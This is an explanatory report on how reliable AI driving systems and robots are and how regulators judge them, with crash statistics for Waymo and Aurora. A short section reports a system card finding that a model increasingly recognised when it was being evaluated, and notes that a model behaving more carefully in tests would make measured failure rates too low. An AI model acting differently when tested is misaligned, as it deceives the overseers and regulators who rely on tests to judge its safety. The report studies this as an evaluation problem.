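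That is remarkable progress, and a 50% success rate is useful when someone can check the result and try again. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in February 2026, the horizon was 14.5 hours at 50% success but only about an hour at 80%. If the usual S-shaped curve through those two points held up to 99%, the horizon there would be about nine seconds. That extrapolation goes too far beyond the two points to trust as a measurement, but it gives some idea of how quickly the horizon shrinks.

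Language models that control robots have also improved quickly but still fail often. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor, but no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% success rate therefore averages very different results across tasks. Each perfect score comes from only ten episodes, as few as in the Tesla track tests at Mcity.

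Results on real robots vary just as much. GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). When used to control a four-legged robot directly, 50 times a second, the model was too slow and kept the robot running for only five seconds.

Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra, as 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports. It spread out a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts. The success rate more than doubled, but the failure rate, which matters more for safety, fell by about a quarter, from 80.4% to 58.8%. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, on five benchmarks, the best system reached a success rate of 80% or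 more on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier.

The highest of the recent figures is a 96% success rate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model that helped a humanoid robot pick metal brackets from bins and place them in order on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or the trial's length. The true failure rate could be as high as 12% if there were 50 attempts, or about 5% if there were 1,000. In the company's own tests of other tasks, the model closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

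A machine that works all day has to succeed again and again. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent:

chance of n successes in a row = (chance of one success)ⁿ

The table applies this to the figures above and to human-driven trucks. At the national rate of 166 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, a truck driving the 240 miles from Dallas to Houston would be in a crash about once in 2,500 trips.

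| Chance of one success | 10 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the threshold for METR's time horizons) | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra with a simulated humanoid) | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 96% (Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorting car parts) | 66% | 1.7% |
| 99.96% (a human-driven truck finishing the run without a police-reported crash) | 99.6% | 96% |
| 99.9996% (the same run without a death) | 99.996% | 99.96% |

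Going from 96% to 99.96% means cutting failures a hundredfold, and reaching the last row means cutting them a hundredfold again. The table is only a rough guide for the humanoid, because its failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

The rows also count different kinds of failure. A robot that picked one bracket a minute with 96% success would fail 2.4 times an hour, and nearly all of those failures would waste only a little time. The robot would match the hourly death rate of human-driven trucks if one failure in 2.5 million killed somebody. A truck can also fail harmlessly, by missing an exit or pulling over unnecessarily. None of these robot tests was designed to measure how often a failure hurts people.

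### When a model can recognise a test

All the calculations so far assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. That assumption is safe for a braking computer but less so for a large language model, which may have learned what tests look like. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated.

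If a model is more careful when a scene looks like a test, its failure rate in testing will be lower than in real use. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but leave it too low. The finding concerns a general-purpose model, but a driving model built on one could inherit its ability to recognise tests, and simulated images may be easy to tell from real ones. The best check is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with recordings from ordinary driving, where nothing indicates a test.

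### Checking the model's path before the truck follows it

Nobody can yet show that a large model is reliable enough by itself, so developers can use run-time assurance, which FAA researchers have assessed for aircraft. In a truck, a second system would check each path the model proposes. If a path failed the check, the truck might brake gently and pull onto the shoulder.

Waymo has built such a layer, a separate system that monitors every path its driving model proposes. In an August blog post, Waymo (2026) rejects designs in which one network turns raw images directly into steering, because engineers can't easily see how it reaches a decision. One reason for the separate system, according to Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads the company's onboard software, is that even the best AI models still hallucinate, meaning they produce convincing but false output (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut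 to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since several rivals hope that a single large model will let them catch up. But it has also driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, which gives its choice of design some credibility.

If a check is written as explicit rules, engineers can certify it by conventional means. The rules might require that the path stay on the paved road, never demand more braking than the tyres can supply, and always leave room to stop behind the vehicle ahead. Engineers can write each rule as a requirement, trace it into the code, test it and sometimes prove that the code meets it. A rule that rejected any command more than half a second old would have prevented the sudden left turn by TuSimple's truck, which was following a command from two and a half minutes earlier.

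Other rules depend on the accuracy of the information they receive. A check that enforces "leave room to stop behind the vehicle ahead" works only if that vehicle has been detected. If the model and the check use the same list of objects, both will miss any car that isn't on it. The check therefore needs its own source of information, such as a radar or lidar whose data does not pass through the model. Even then, a simple obstacle detector may confuse a plastic bag with a rock. Developers turned to large models because they needed to make distinctions like this.

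Waymo's monitoring layer is based on AI. It may recognise dangers that are hard to express as rules, but its developers can't certify it by conventional methods and have to establish its failure rate by testing. They also need evidence that it is independent of the driving system it checks. Waymo describes a foundation model in which the same component generates the vehicle's path and signals for checking that path. The check may have separate inputs too, but a fault in the shared component could affect both the path and the signals used to judge it.

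Suppose a model proposes a deadly path once every 100 hours, and each one that a safety check misses kills one person. To match the death rate of human-driven trucks, about one per million hours, the check could miss no more than 1 in 10,000 of these paths. If it misses 1% of them because it shares a blind spot with the model, there will be a death every 10,000 hours, a hundred times the human rate.

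Showing that the check misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 deadly proposals would take about 30,000 of them without a miss. At one every 100 hours on the road, collecting them would take 3 million hours, no less than testing the complete truck. Engineers can save time by feeding the check millions of artificial bad paths in a simulator, or by proving for some rules that no bad path can pass. But the artificial paths must resemble the mistakes the model really makes, and the simulator must reproduce what the check's sensors would detect.

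The check must also allow good paths. If it examines ten paths a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, the truck will switch to its fallback needlessly about once every 28 hours, or every 1,700 miles at 60 mph. A needless stop in an interstate lane could cause a fatal crash. Loosening the rules would reduce these stops but let more dangerous paths through, so a developer has to report how often the check makes each kind of error, using the same version and settings for both.

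Finally, the check has to act while the truck still has a safe alternative. If the truck is traveling at 65 mph and the check rejects its path 200 feet from a stopped car, the rejection is correct but too late, because even an emergency stop takes more than 200 feet. The check's developer must show that the truck can still reach a safe stop from every state the check allows, including on a wet road, with a full load and after a sensor has failed. This limits the truck's speed, because the check can permit a speed only if the check's own sensors can detect a hazard far enough ahead for the truck to stop.

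## What regulators require before driverless vehicles may operate

Whether a developer must show its evidence to anyone outside the company depends on where its trucks drive. Between Dallas and Houston, a developer does not need federal approval of its driving software before removing the human observer from the cab. In California, the same truck would first need a million test miles and a state permit. In the European Union (EU), an approval authority would have to accept the developer's argument that the truck is safe. None of these jurisdictions sets a binding maximum rate of crashes or deaths.

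| Regime | Evidence required before launch | Who judges it | Numerical limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Certification that the vehicle's equipment meets federal standards | The manufacturer; NHTSA can investigate afterwards | None |
| Texas | The company's own statements about the vehicle | The state motor vehicle department, which checks the application | None |
| California | One million test miles for a heavy truck, and a safety case covering 14 areas | The state motor vehicle department | None |
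| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | An audited safety management system, a safety case and test results | An approval authority | None |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Similar documents, plus set performance in certain scenarios | An approval authority | An optional 1 death per 10 million hours |

### What US federal law covers

The federal safety standards used in US self-certification cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in light vehicles that no human will drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance as any other. But according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog run by the law firm Covington, NHTSA described whether a vehicle brakes at the right moment as "an independent question relating to Automated Driving System (ADS) performance". No federal standard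 addresses that question, so a truck could meet every standard and still fail to brake for a stopped car.

NHTSA sets no standard for driving competence before launch, but it can investigate competence after crashes. In May 2026 it opened an investigation of Avride, a developer whose vehicles had crashed in Texas, over concerns about how the vehicles changed lanes, responded to other vehicles and dealt with stationary objects that partly blocked the lane ahead.

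Federal officials review some driverless vehicles before launch, but only because those vehicles lack equipment that federal safety standards require. The robotaxi company Zoox builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, so it needed an exemption from parts of eight standards. To grant one, NHTSA generally has to find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. In the summer of 2026, it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. A tractor-trailer that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet the standards without an exemption, so it can launch without a federal safety review even if nobody ever sits behind the wheel.

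In its final days, the previous administration proposed AV STEP as a partial remedy. According to the National Law Review, the voluntary program would have added to companies' existing routes to exemptions. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. Companies had indicated that few would take part, and safety advocates thought a voluntary program was too weak. Both concerns were reasonable, since a developer with poor evidence could have stayed out.

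### The planned standards for driving competence

The federal government now plans to regulate the competence of driverless vehicles directly. On September 3, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) announced a national strategy whose aims include the first safety standards for that competence. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) points out that the strategy itself creates no binding obligations. NHTSA is still working on an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which asks for comments before the agency drafts a rule. The agency would normally then publish a proposal, take more comments and issue a final rule.

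The research behind the standards is also at an early stage. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the standards. If it runs its full term, the consortium will end in 2029. Aurora's partner Roush could have built a few thousand driverless trucks by then, at its planned rate of 1,000 a year.

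In a March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described work on simulation, on track tests that mix real and virtual objects, and on objective ways to choose scenarios. It is also studying trip recorders that would capture what was around a car or truck, so that the agency could check whether the vehicle had detected a pedestrian and would not have to rely on the developer's sensor data. The rule changes in the report are much more modest, adapting existing standards on lighting, windshields and transmissions to vehicles without manual controls.

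Progress has been slow partly because the Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires federal standards to be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether they comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers, stresses this requirement in its comments to NHTSA. A rule that software must "drive carefully" would not qualify, because two engineers could test the same truck and disagree about the result. Regulators could require a truck traveling at 65 mph to stop for a dummy on a test track, but passing that test would be weak evidence of how often the truck fails on the road.

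Until standards exist, NHTSA offers voluntary guidance, which it is updating for the first time since 2017. The new version may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and deployment without a driver. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

### Federal trucking rules and the bills in Congress

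The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates how trucking companies operate their vehicles. Its most immediate obstacle to running trucks with empty cabs was a rule that a driver who stops on a highway must get out and place warning devices, such as reflective triangles, on the road. Aurora wanted to use flashing beacons on the truck instead.

FMCSA refused Aurora's request for an exemption, and Aurora sued. The company dropped its lawsuit in October 2025, and in January 2026 FMCSA granted a temporary waiver, which other operators could also use. The agency later extended the waiver to July 9 and asked for comments on Aurora's request for a five-year exemption. FMCSA granted the warning-beacon exemption in October 2026.

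A truck stopped in the road is dangerous, but to judge the request, FMCSA needed to know only whether approaching drivers notice a beacon as early as they notice triangles. It could decide without knowing how often the truck stops in a lane unnecessarily or whether the software can detect a person on the shoulder. FMCSA is now developing broader amendments on how companies may operate driverless trucks.

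Congress could move faster than either agency. In late May 2026, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill. It would set federal safety requirements for commercial automated vehicles, which FMCSA would oversee, and require companies to report incidents. A human would have to stay aboard automated school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials. The bill would also let FMCSA override certain state rules, which may help explain why the industry has largely supported it.

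The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would likewise direct NHTSA to write safety regulations specific to automated vehicles, and it would allow developers to leave out manual controls. Inside Global Tech still listed both bills as pending in late June. If the bills pass, agencies will still have to write the detailed requirements and will face the same shortage of agreed tests.

### Texas and California

The national strategy keeps the traditional division of authority, in which NHTSA regulates the vehicle and states handle licensing, registration and traffic law. This division worked well when the vehicle and the driver were separate. An automated driving system (ADS) is both the driver and part of the vehicle, so a state that wants to examine the driver also has to examine part of the vehicle.

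In Texas, a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, requires a company to get authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it runs driverless vehicles commercially. The authorization depends mainly on the company's own statements, including that the vehicle can obey traffic laws and can reach a safe stop if its driving system fails. The law sets no minimum test mileage and does not require the company to submit a safety case for review.

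California had banned driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds altogether. On April 28, 2026, it adopted rules that let developers apply to test and deploy heavy trucks. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the stages:

1. The company tests the truck for 500,000 miles with a safety driver aboard.
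2. It tests the truck for another 500,000 miles without one.
3. It applies for a permit to deploy the truck commercially.

At least 200,000 of the million miles must be driven in California, according to Covington (2026). Up to 800,000 can come from another state, such as Texas. Ten trucks that each drove 1,000 miles a day could cover the full distance in 100 days. The California miles are too few to show much about crashes on the state's roads. Human-driven trucks average one police-reported crash every 600,000 miles, so a truck that crashed three times as often would still have a 37% chance of driving 200,000 miles without one. Even a million miles is too few to show much about deaths, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

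The safety case California requires must cover at least 14 areas the department has identified. The department evaluates the substance of the safety case and may bring in outside experts. This is a much stronger check than the voluntary assessments companies send to NHTSA, which neither approves nor comments on them. Some commenters objected that the state was asking for more than UL 4600's definition of a safety case, but the department kept the requirement.

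The standard for approval is the weak point because it is vague. Before issuing a deployment permit, the department must find that the company has done enough testing to show that its system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of death, injury or accident, but the rules do not define "unreasonable". One official could accept a truck that matches the average human driver while another insisted on half the human death rate, and both would be following the rules. Developers can't know in advance how much evidence will be enough, and the public can't easily tell whether the department held two companies to the same standard.

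The department can limit the harm from its mistakes by restricting a company's fleet size, routes and speed, or the weather in which its trucks drive, and by revoking permits. Restrictions can limit deaths even if the department doesn't know the trucks' true death rate. If it allowed a company only 20 trucks, each driving 12 hours a day at 60 mph, they would cover about 5.3 million miles a year. Even if they were ten times as deadly as human-driven trucks, they would average less than one death a year.

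The rules also cover operation. When emergency officials close an area, a company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes. It must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and report system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. The company needs the department's approval for certain changes to a permitted service.

California's rules may not all last. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have promised legal action, and some state and federal politicians want to overturn the rules. California also requires a two-way voice link and a visible sign that the automated driving system is on, but Covington warns that federal law may override such design requirements.

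### The two UN instruments

The broadest attempt at a common standard comes from the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which adopted two texts at its June 2026 session. The texts share most of their technical content but differ in legal force (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

UN Regulation 185 is for places that use type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds countries that apply it, and they recognize each other's approvals. It covers goods vehicles, including the heaviest class, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on July 30, and it will take effect after six months, probably on January 30, 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object. Individual countries can also decline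 to apply it.

Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 serves as a template for a wider group of countries that includes the United States, China and Canada. The US delegation supported it, but that did not change American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process to adopt all or part of a GTR. If a country concludes that it can't, it gives the forum its reasons in writing.

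Both texts require a manufacturer to produce several kinds of evidence:

- **A safety management system.** It must cover the vehicle's whole life, from design to retirement, and auditors check it.
- **Tests.** The company combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. It must also show that its simulator is credible.
- **A safety case.** The company presents its claims, arguments and evidence to the approval authority or a designated assessor.
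- **In-service monitoring.** After launch, the company must collect safety data and report significant events.

The simulation rules are unusually detailed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft even covers the qualifications of people who work on the simulation tools, which it considers excessive for a text meant to focus on performance. But road data alone can't validate a simulator for rare crashes, so an assessor needs to know how engineers built it and whether they were competent. The Alliance is more persuasive when it objects that the draft never specifies how much validation is sufficient, because a company could satisfy every rule about the quality of its simulator and still not know whether it had run enough scenarios.

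### The "competent and careful" driver

The GTR's main safety requirement is that an ADS perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". This is probably stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The difference should be smaller for trucks than for cars, because truck drivers in fatal crashes are much less likely to be drunk.

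The requirement does not specify a crash rate for such a driver. Suppose one manufacturer uses the average US rate for large trucks, 1.62 deaths per 100 million miles. Another excludes crashes involving drunk, speeding or tired truck drivers, which lowers the rate to 1.08. With mileage as the only evidence, the first could claim with 95% confidence to have met the requirement after 185 million miles without a death, while the second would need 278 million to make the same claim.

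Draft UN guidance allows this variety. It uses the competent and careful driver as a general comparison and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They may compare the system with a model of a reference driver, assess particular behaviors, or combine methods, and the guidance doesn't presume that any of these is better. Manufacturers that use crash data must select and interpret it appropriately. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document on WP.29's November agenda.

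The manufacturer's choice matters more because countries recognize each other's approvals. If one country's authority accepts a weak comparison, trucks with that approval could be sold in other participating countries, though national traffic law still partly determines whether they may drive without a person on a given road. Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence would also apply to countries that recognize an approval, and the UK's representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. Other countries therefore depend heavily on that authority's judgement.

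### Why the UN texts avoid a pass mark

Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told WP.29 in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass or fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, similarly contrasts the safety case with a single performance measure.

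Regulators have good practical reasons for this choice. The texts must cover both a car that drives itself only in traffic jams and a truck with an empty cab, in countries with different roads and traffic laws. They are also meant to be neutral between technologies. A fixed test for one of these vehicles could be useless for another, and developers could tune their software to a published list of scenarios. A maximum death rate would avoid that problem, but no developer could prove that its vehicles met the limit by test driving alone before launch.

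The drawback is that much of the decision depends on an assessor's judgement. The Alliance objects that the "competent and careful" requirement has no defined baseline and no stated way to verify that a system matches it. Although the Alliance supported adoption of the GTR at UN level, it therefore considers the requirement unsuitable as a US standard and recommends scenario-based measures and acceptance criteria instead.

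The Alliance also objects to a draft rule that the driving behavior of an ADS "shall not cause collisions". It argues that no system can guarantee this, because sensors get blocked and other road users are unpredictable. Testing cannot prove compliance, because however many miles a truck drives without causing a collision, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate of causing them will be above zero. A collision after launch could still show that the truck had broken the rule, if investigators agreed on the cause.

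The Alliance would replace this rule with a requirement that vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk". That is more realistic, but unless the term is defined, developers would face the same uncertainty as they do under California's permit standard. The industry's proposal would be objective only if someone also set a numerical limit on risk.

Work on the next version has begun. In October 2026 the UK submitted a list of inconsistencies in the texts, including requirements with no instructions for assessing them. Japan asked the working group to consider systems in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. It pointed out that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of a crash. The Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would cover its data, training, testing and changes. Like the rest of the UN approach, this would regulate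 how a company works rather than set a required accuracy for its model.

### The United Kingdom and China

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act leaves ministers to decide what level of safety that phrase requires in practice. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

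China's mandatory standard builds on the draft GTR, so it starts from the same safety case and management system as the UN. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative said in January 2026 that the national rules have additional and more detailed provisions.

### The EU's figure of one death in 10 million hours

The EU has come closest to setting a numerical limit. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers type approval of fully automated vehicles, including trucks that carry goods along a fixed route between two hubs. The European Commission has since amended the regulation, but the 2022 text shows its original approach.

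Unlike California, the EU defines unreasonable risk. The term means a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, taking into account crash data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of technology. It must give the approval authority that criterion, its test results and their uncertainty, none of which appear in Aurora's public safety report.

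In a footnote, the Commission suggests a criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). It calls the figure "indicative" and bases it on EU crash data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that this leaves no unreasonable risk, so a truck that misses the figure can still get approval.

The same formula as for test miles gives the time needed to demonstrate it with 95% confidence:

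3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour = 30 million hours without a death

The test would require about 30 million hours of driving without a death. One truck driving day and night would need about 3,400 years to complete it, and 1,000 trucks would need 3.4 years. At 60 mph, the trucks would cover 1.8 billion miles. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles amount to only about 10 million hours if its cars average 20 mph. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to 47 million hours.

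Other evidence could shorten the test. If an assessor were already 90% confident that the truck met a target ten times stricter than the EU's figure, conservative Bayesian inference would require 8.3 million hours without a death. That would take 1,000 trucks about 11 months, which is still far too long for a test before launch.

Human-driven trucks in the United States are currently involved in 0.97 deaths per million hours at 60 mph, nearly ten times the EU's figure. At that rate, a fleet would be involved in about 29 deaths over 30 million hours. A regulator would therefore learn fairly early if a fleet was far from meeting the EU's figure, but would need years to confirm that a fleet had met it.

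The footnote does not specify whether to count deaths that other people cause. This could decide whether a truck meets the figure. If deaths count when a car runs into the back of the truck, for example, the truck might have to prevent many crashes that other drivers cause.

Measuring deaths per hour also favors slow vehicles. One death in 10 million hours is 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles for a shuttle that averages 15 mph, but 0.17 for a truck that averages 60 mph, so the truck has to be four times as safe per mile to meet the same criterion.

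The EU criterion covers deaths from all causes together, while ISO 26262 sets a separate hardware target for each safety goal. If a truck had ten level D goals, each violated once in 100 million hours, and every violation killed someone, hardware faults would use up the EU's allowance and leave none for other causes, such as a neural network failing to detect a pedestrian.

### EU limits for particular scenarios

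The EU regulation also sets firmer requirements for specific situations. In towns and on rural roads, for example, a vehicle traveling at up to 37 mph must avoid a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view. If something hides the pedestrian until the last moment, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 12 mph. The authority or its technical service verifies the manufacturer's claims through spot checks and tests, and may test any requirement in the regulation.

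The rule for a car that cuts in front is precise enough to calculate. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other car enters the lane, is longer than:

closing speed ÷ (2 × braking rate) + 0.25 seconds

The closing speed is how much faster the automated vehicle is moving. The quarter of a second allows for the delay before the brakes reach full force. For most vehicles, the regulation assumes a braking rate of 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 37 mph, the limit is then 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 90 feet.

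That braking rate is too high for some trucks. A loaded tractor-trailer that needs 40% more stopping distance than a car braking at 7.06 m/s² can brake at only about 5 m/s². At the same closing speed it needs 1.90 seconds, or 104 feet, and air brakes may respond more slowly than the formula assumes. If a car cut in between 90 and 104 feet ahead, the rule would require the truck to avoid a collision that braking alone could not prevent.

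A manufacturer may depart from these values if it documents its assumptions, shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk and supports its case with monitoring data from vehicles in service. Heavy trucks need this flexibility, but it requires authorities to judge the physics and the safety argument together. Passing these scenarios would show that the truck can handle the specified cut-ins and pedestrians, but its overall death rate would still depend on how often it meets other situations.

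## What the record after launch shows, and how updates are checked

No authority requires a proven crash rate before launch, so most of the evidence on how often driverless vehicles crash comes from those already in service. Waymo has by far the longest record. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly on city streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

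### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table's human column estimates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance. The totals are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

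| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
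| Injury, cyclist involved | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The latest peer-reviewed version, which Waymo's own researchers published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections, according to Waymo's summary. The distance has since grown almost fivefold and the percentages have barely changed, so chance is unlikely to explain the early results.

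In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who don't work for Waymo, found a smaller reduction. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those on private property, those with a human driving and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the remaining 736 to the police, and 64 of those 159 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

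Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study is a preprint and depends on reading short, partly redacted descriptions. However, Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against the robotaxis.

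### Disputes over the human benchmark

Human drivers don't report many of their crashes to the police, whereas robotaxi companies must report theirs to NHTSA. Waymo therefore assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human benchmark by 47% to compensate. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. The correction is a national estimate, and the true figure may vary by city.

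The choice of streets matters much more in San Francisco. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. The table gives human drivers' injury crashes per million miles under each method.

| | IIHS benchmark | IIHS benchmark with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
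| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two methods agree almost exactly once both allow for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times the corrected IIHS one. Dense city streets have more crashes per mile, so a higher benchmark is reasonable, but the size of the reduction there depends heavily on the weighting. Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in the city is 90% below its own benchmark and 64% below the corrected IIHS one.

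Some comparisons also use the wrong unit. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi fleet's crash rate includes each of its cars that crashes, so the second number is the right comparison. Using the first would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

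Waymo would also like to compare its cars with only sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Insurance claims are a partial substitute. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Differences in safety equipment between older and newer human-driven cars therefore explain little of the gap.

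Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty robotaxi, and 81% of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone aboard. Empty cars explain some of the fall in injuries, but they can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

Differences in road type are harder to correct for. Both comparisons leave out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped, and none of its large markets gets much snow. The results are good evidence about those streets, but they don't give a crash rate for icy or unmapped roads.

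### Whether the record settles the death rate

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one, though it is getting close. The human drivers in the IIHS study were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a rate that would mean about six over the distance Waymo has driven.

Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after a second vehicle struck him. Waymo counts only three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so probably two or three were fatal.

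Two fatal crashes would put the best estimate at 0.7 per 100 million miles and the 95% upper bound at 2.3. Three would put them at 1.1 and 2.9. The most likely rate is therefore a third to a half of the human rate, but the data can't quite rule out one as high as the human rate. Another 100 million miles without a fatal crash, about what Waymo drove in the first half of 2026, would bring both upper bounds below the human rate of 2.2.

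### The much shorter record of driverless trucks

Aurora's trucks had driven about 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025 and 250,000 by January 2026, according to Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The total reached 440,000 by June 2026, according to Paxton (2026) in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that the driverless fleet had only five trucks in October 2025 and that Aurora planned to have ten by the end of the year.

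"Driverless" here means the software did the driving. The cab was usually occupied, because Aurora put an observer back in it at Paccar's request within weeks of the launch. The trucks designed to run without that observer, based on International's LT series, had not yet launched when Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) appeared in May. Aurora has since launched them (Aurora, 2026).

If nobody died over the 440,000 miles, the 95% upper bound is:

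3 ÷ 0.44 million miles = about 680 deaths per 100 million miles

That is 420 times the rate for human-driven trucks. The record is also too short to draw many conclusions about ordinary crashes. At the national average rate, human-driven trucks would be expected to have 0.7 police-reported crashes over that distance. They would have a 48% chance of having none and an 85% chance of having no injury crashes.

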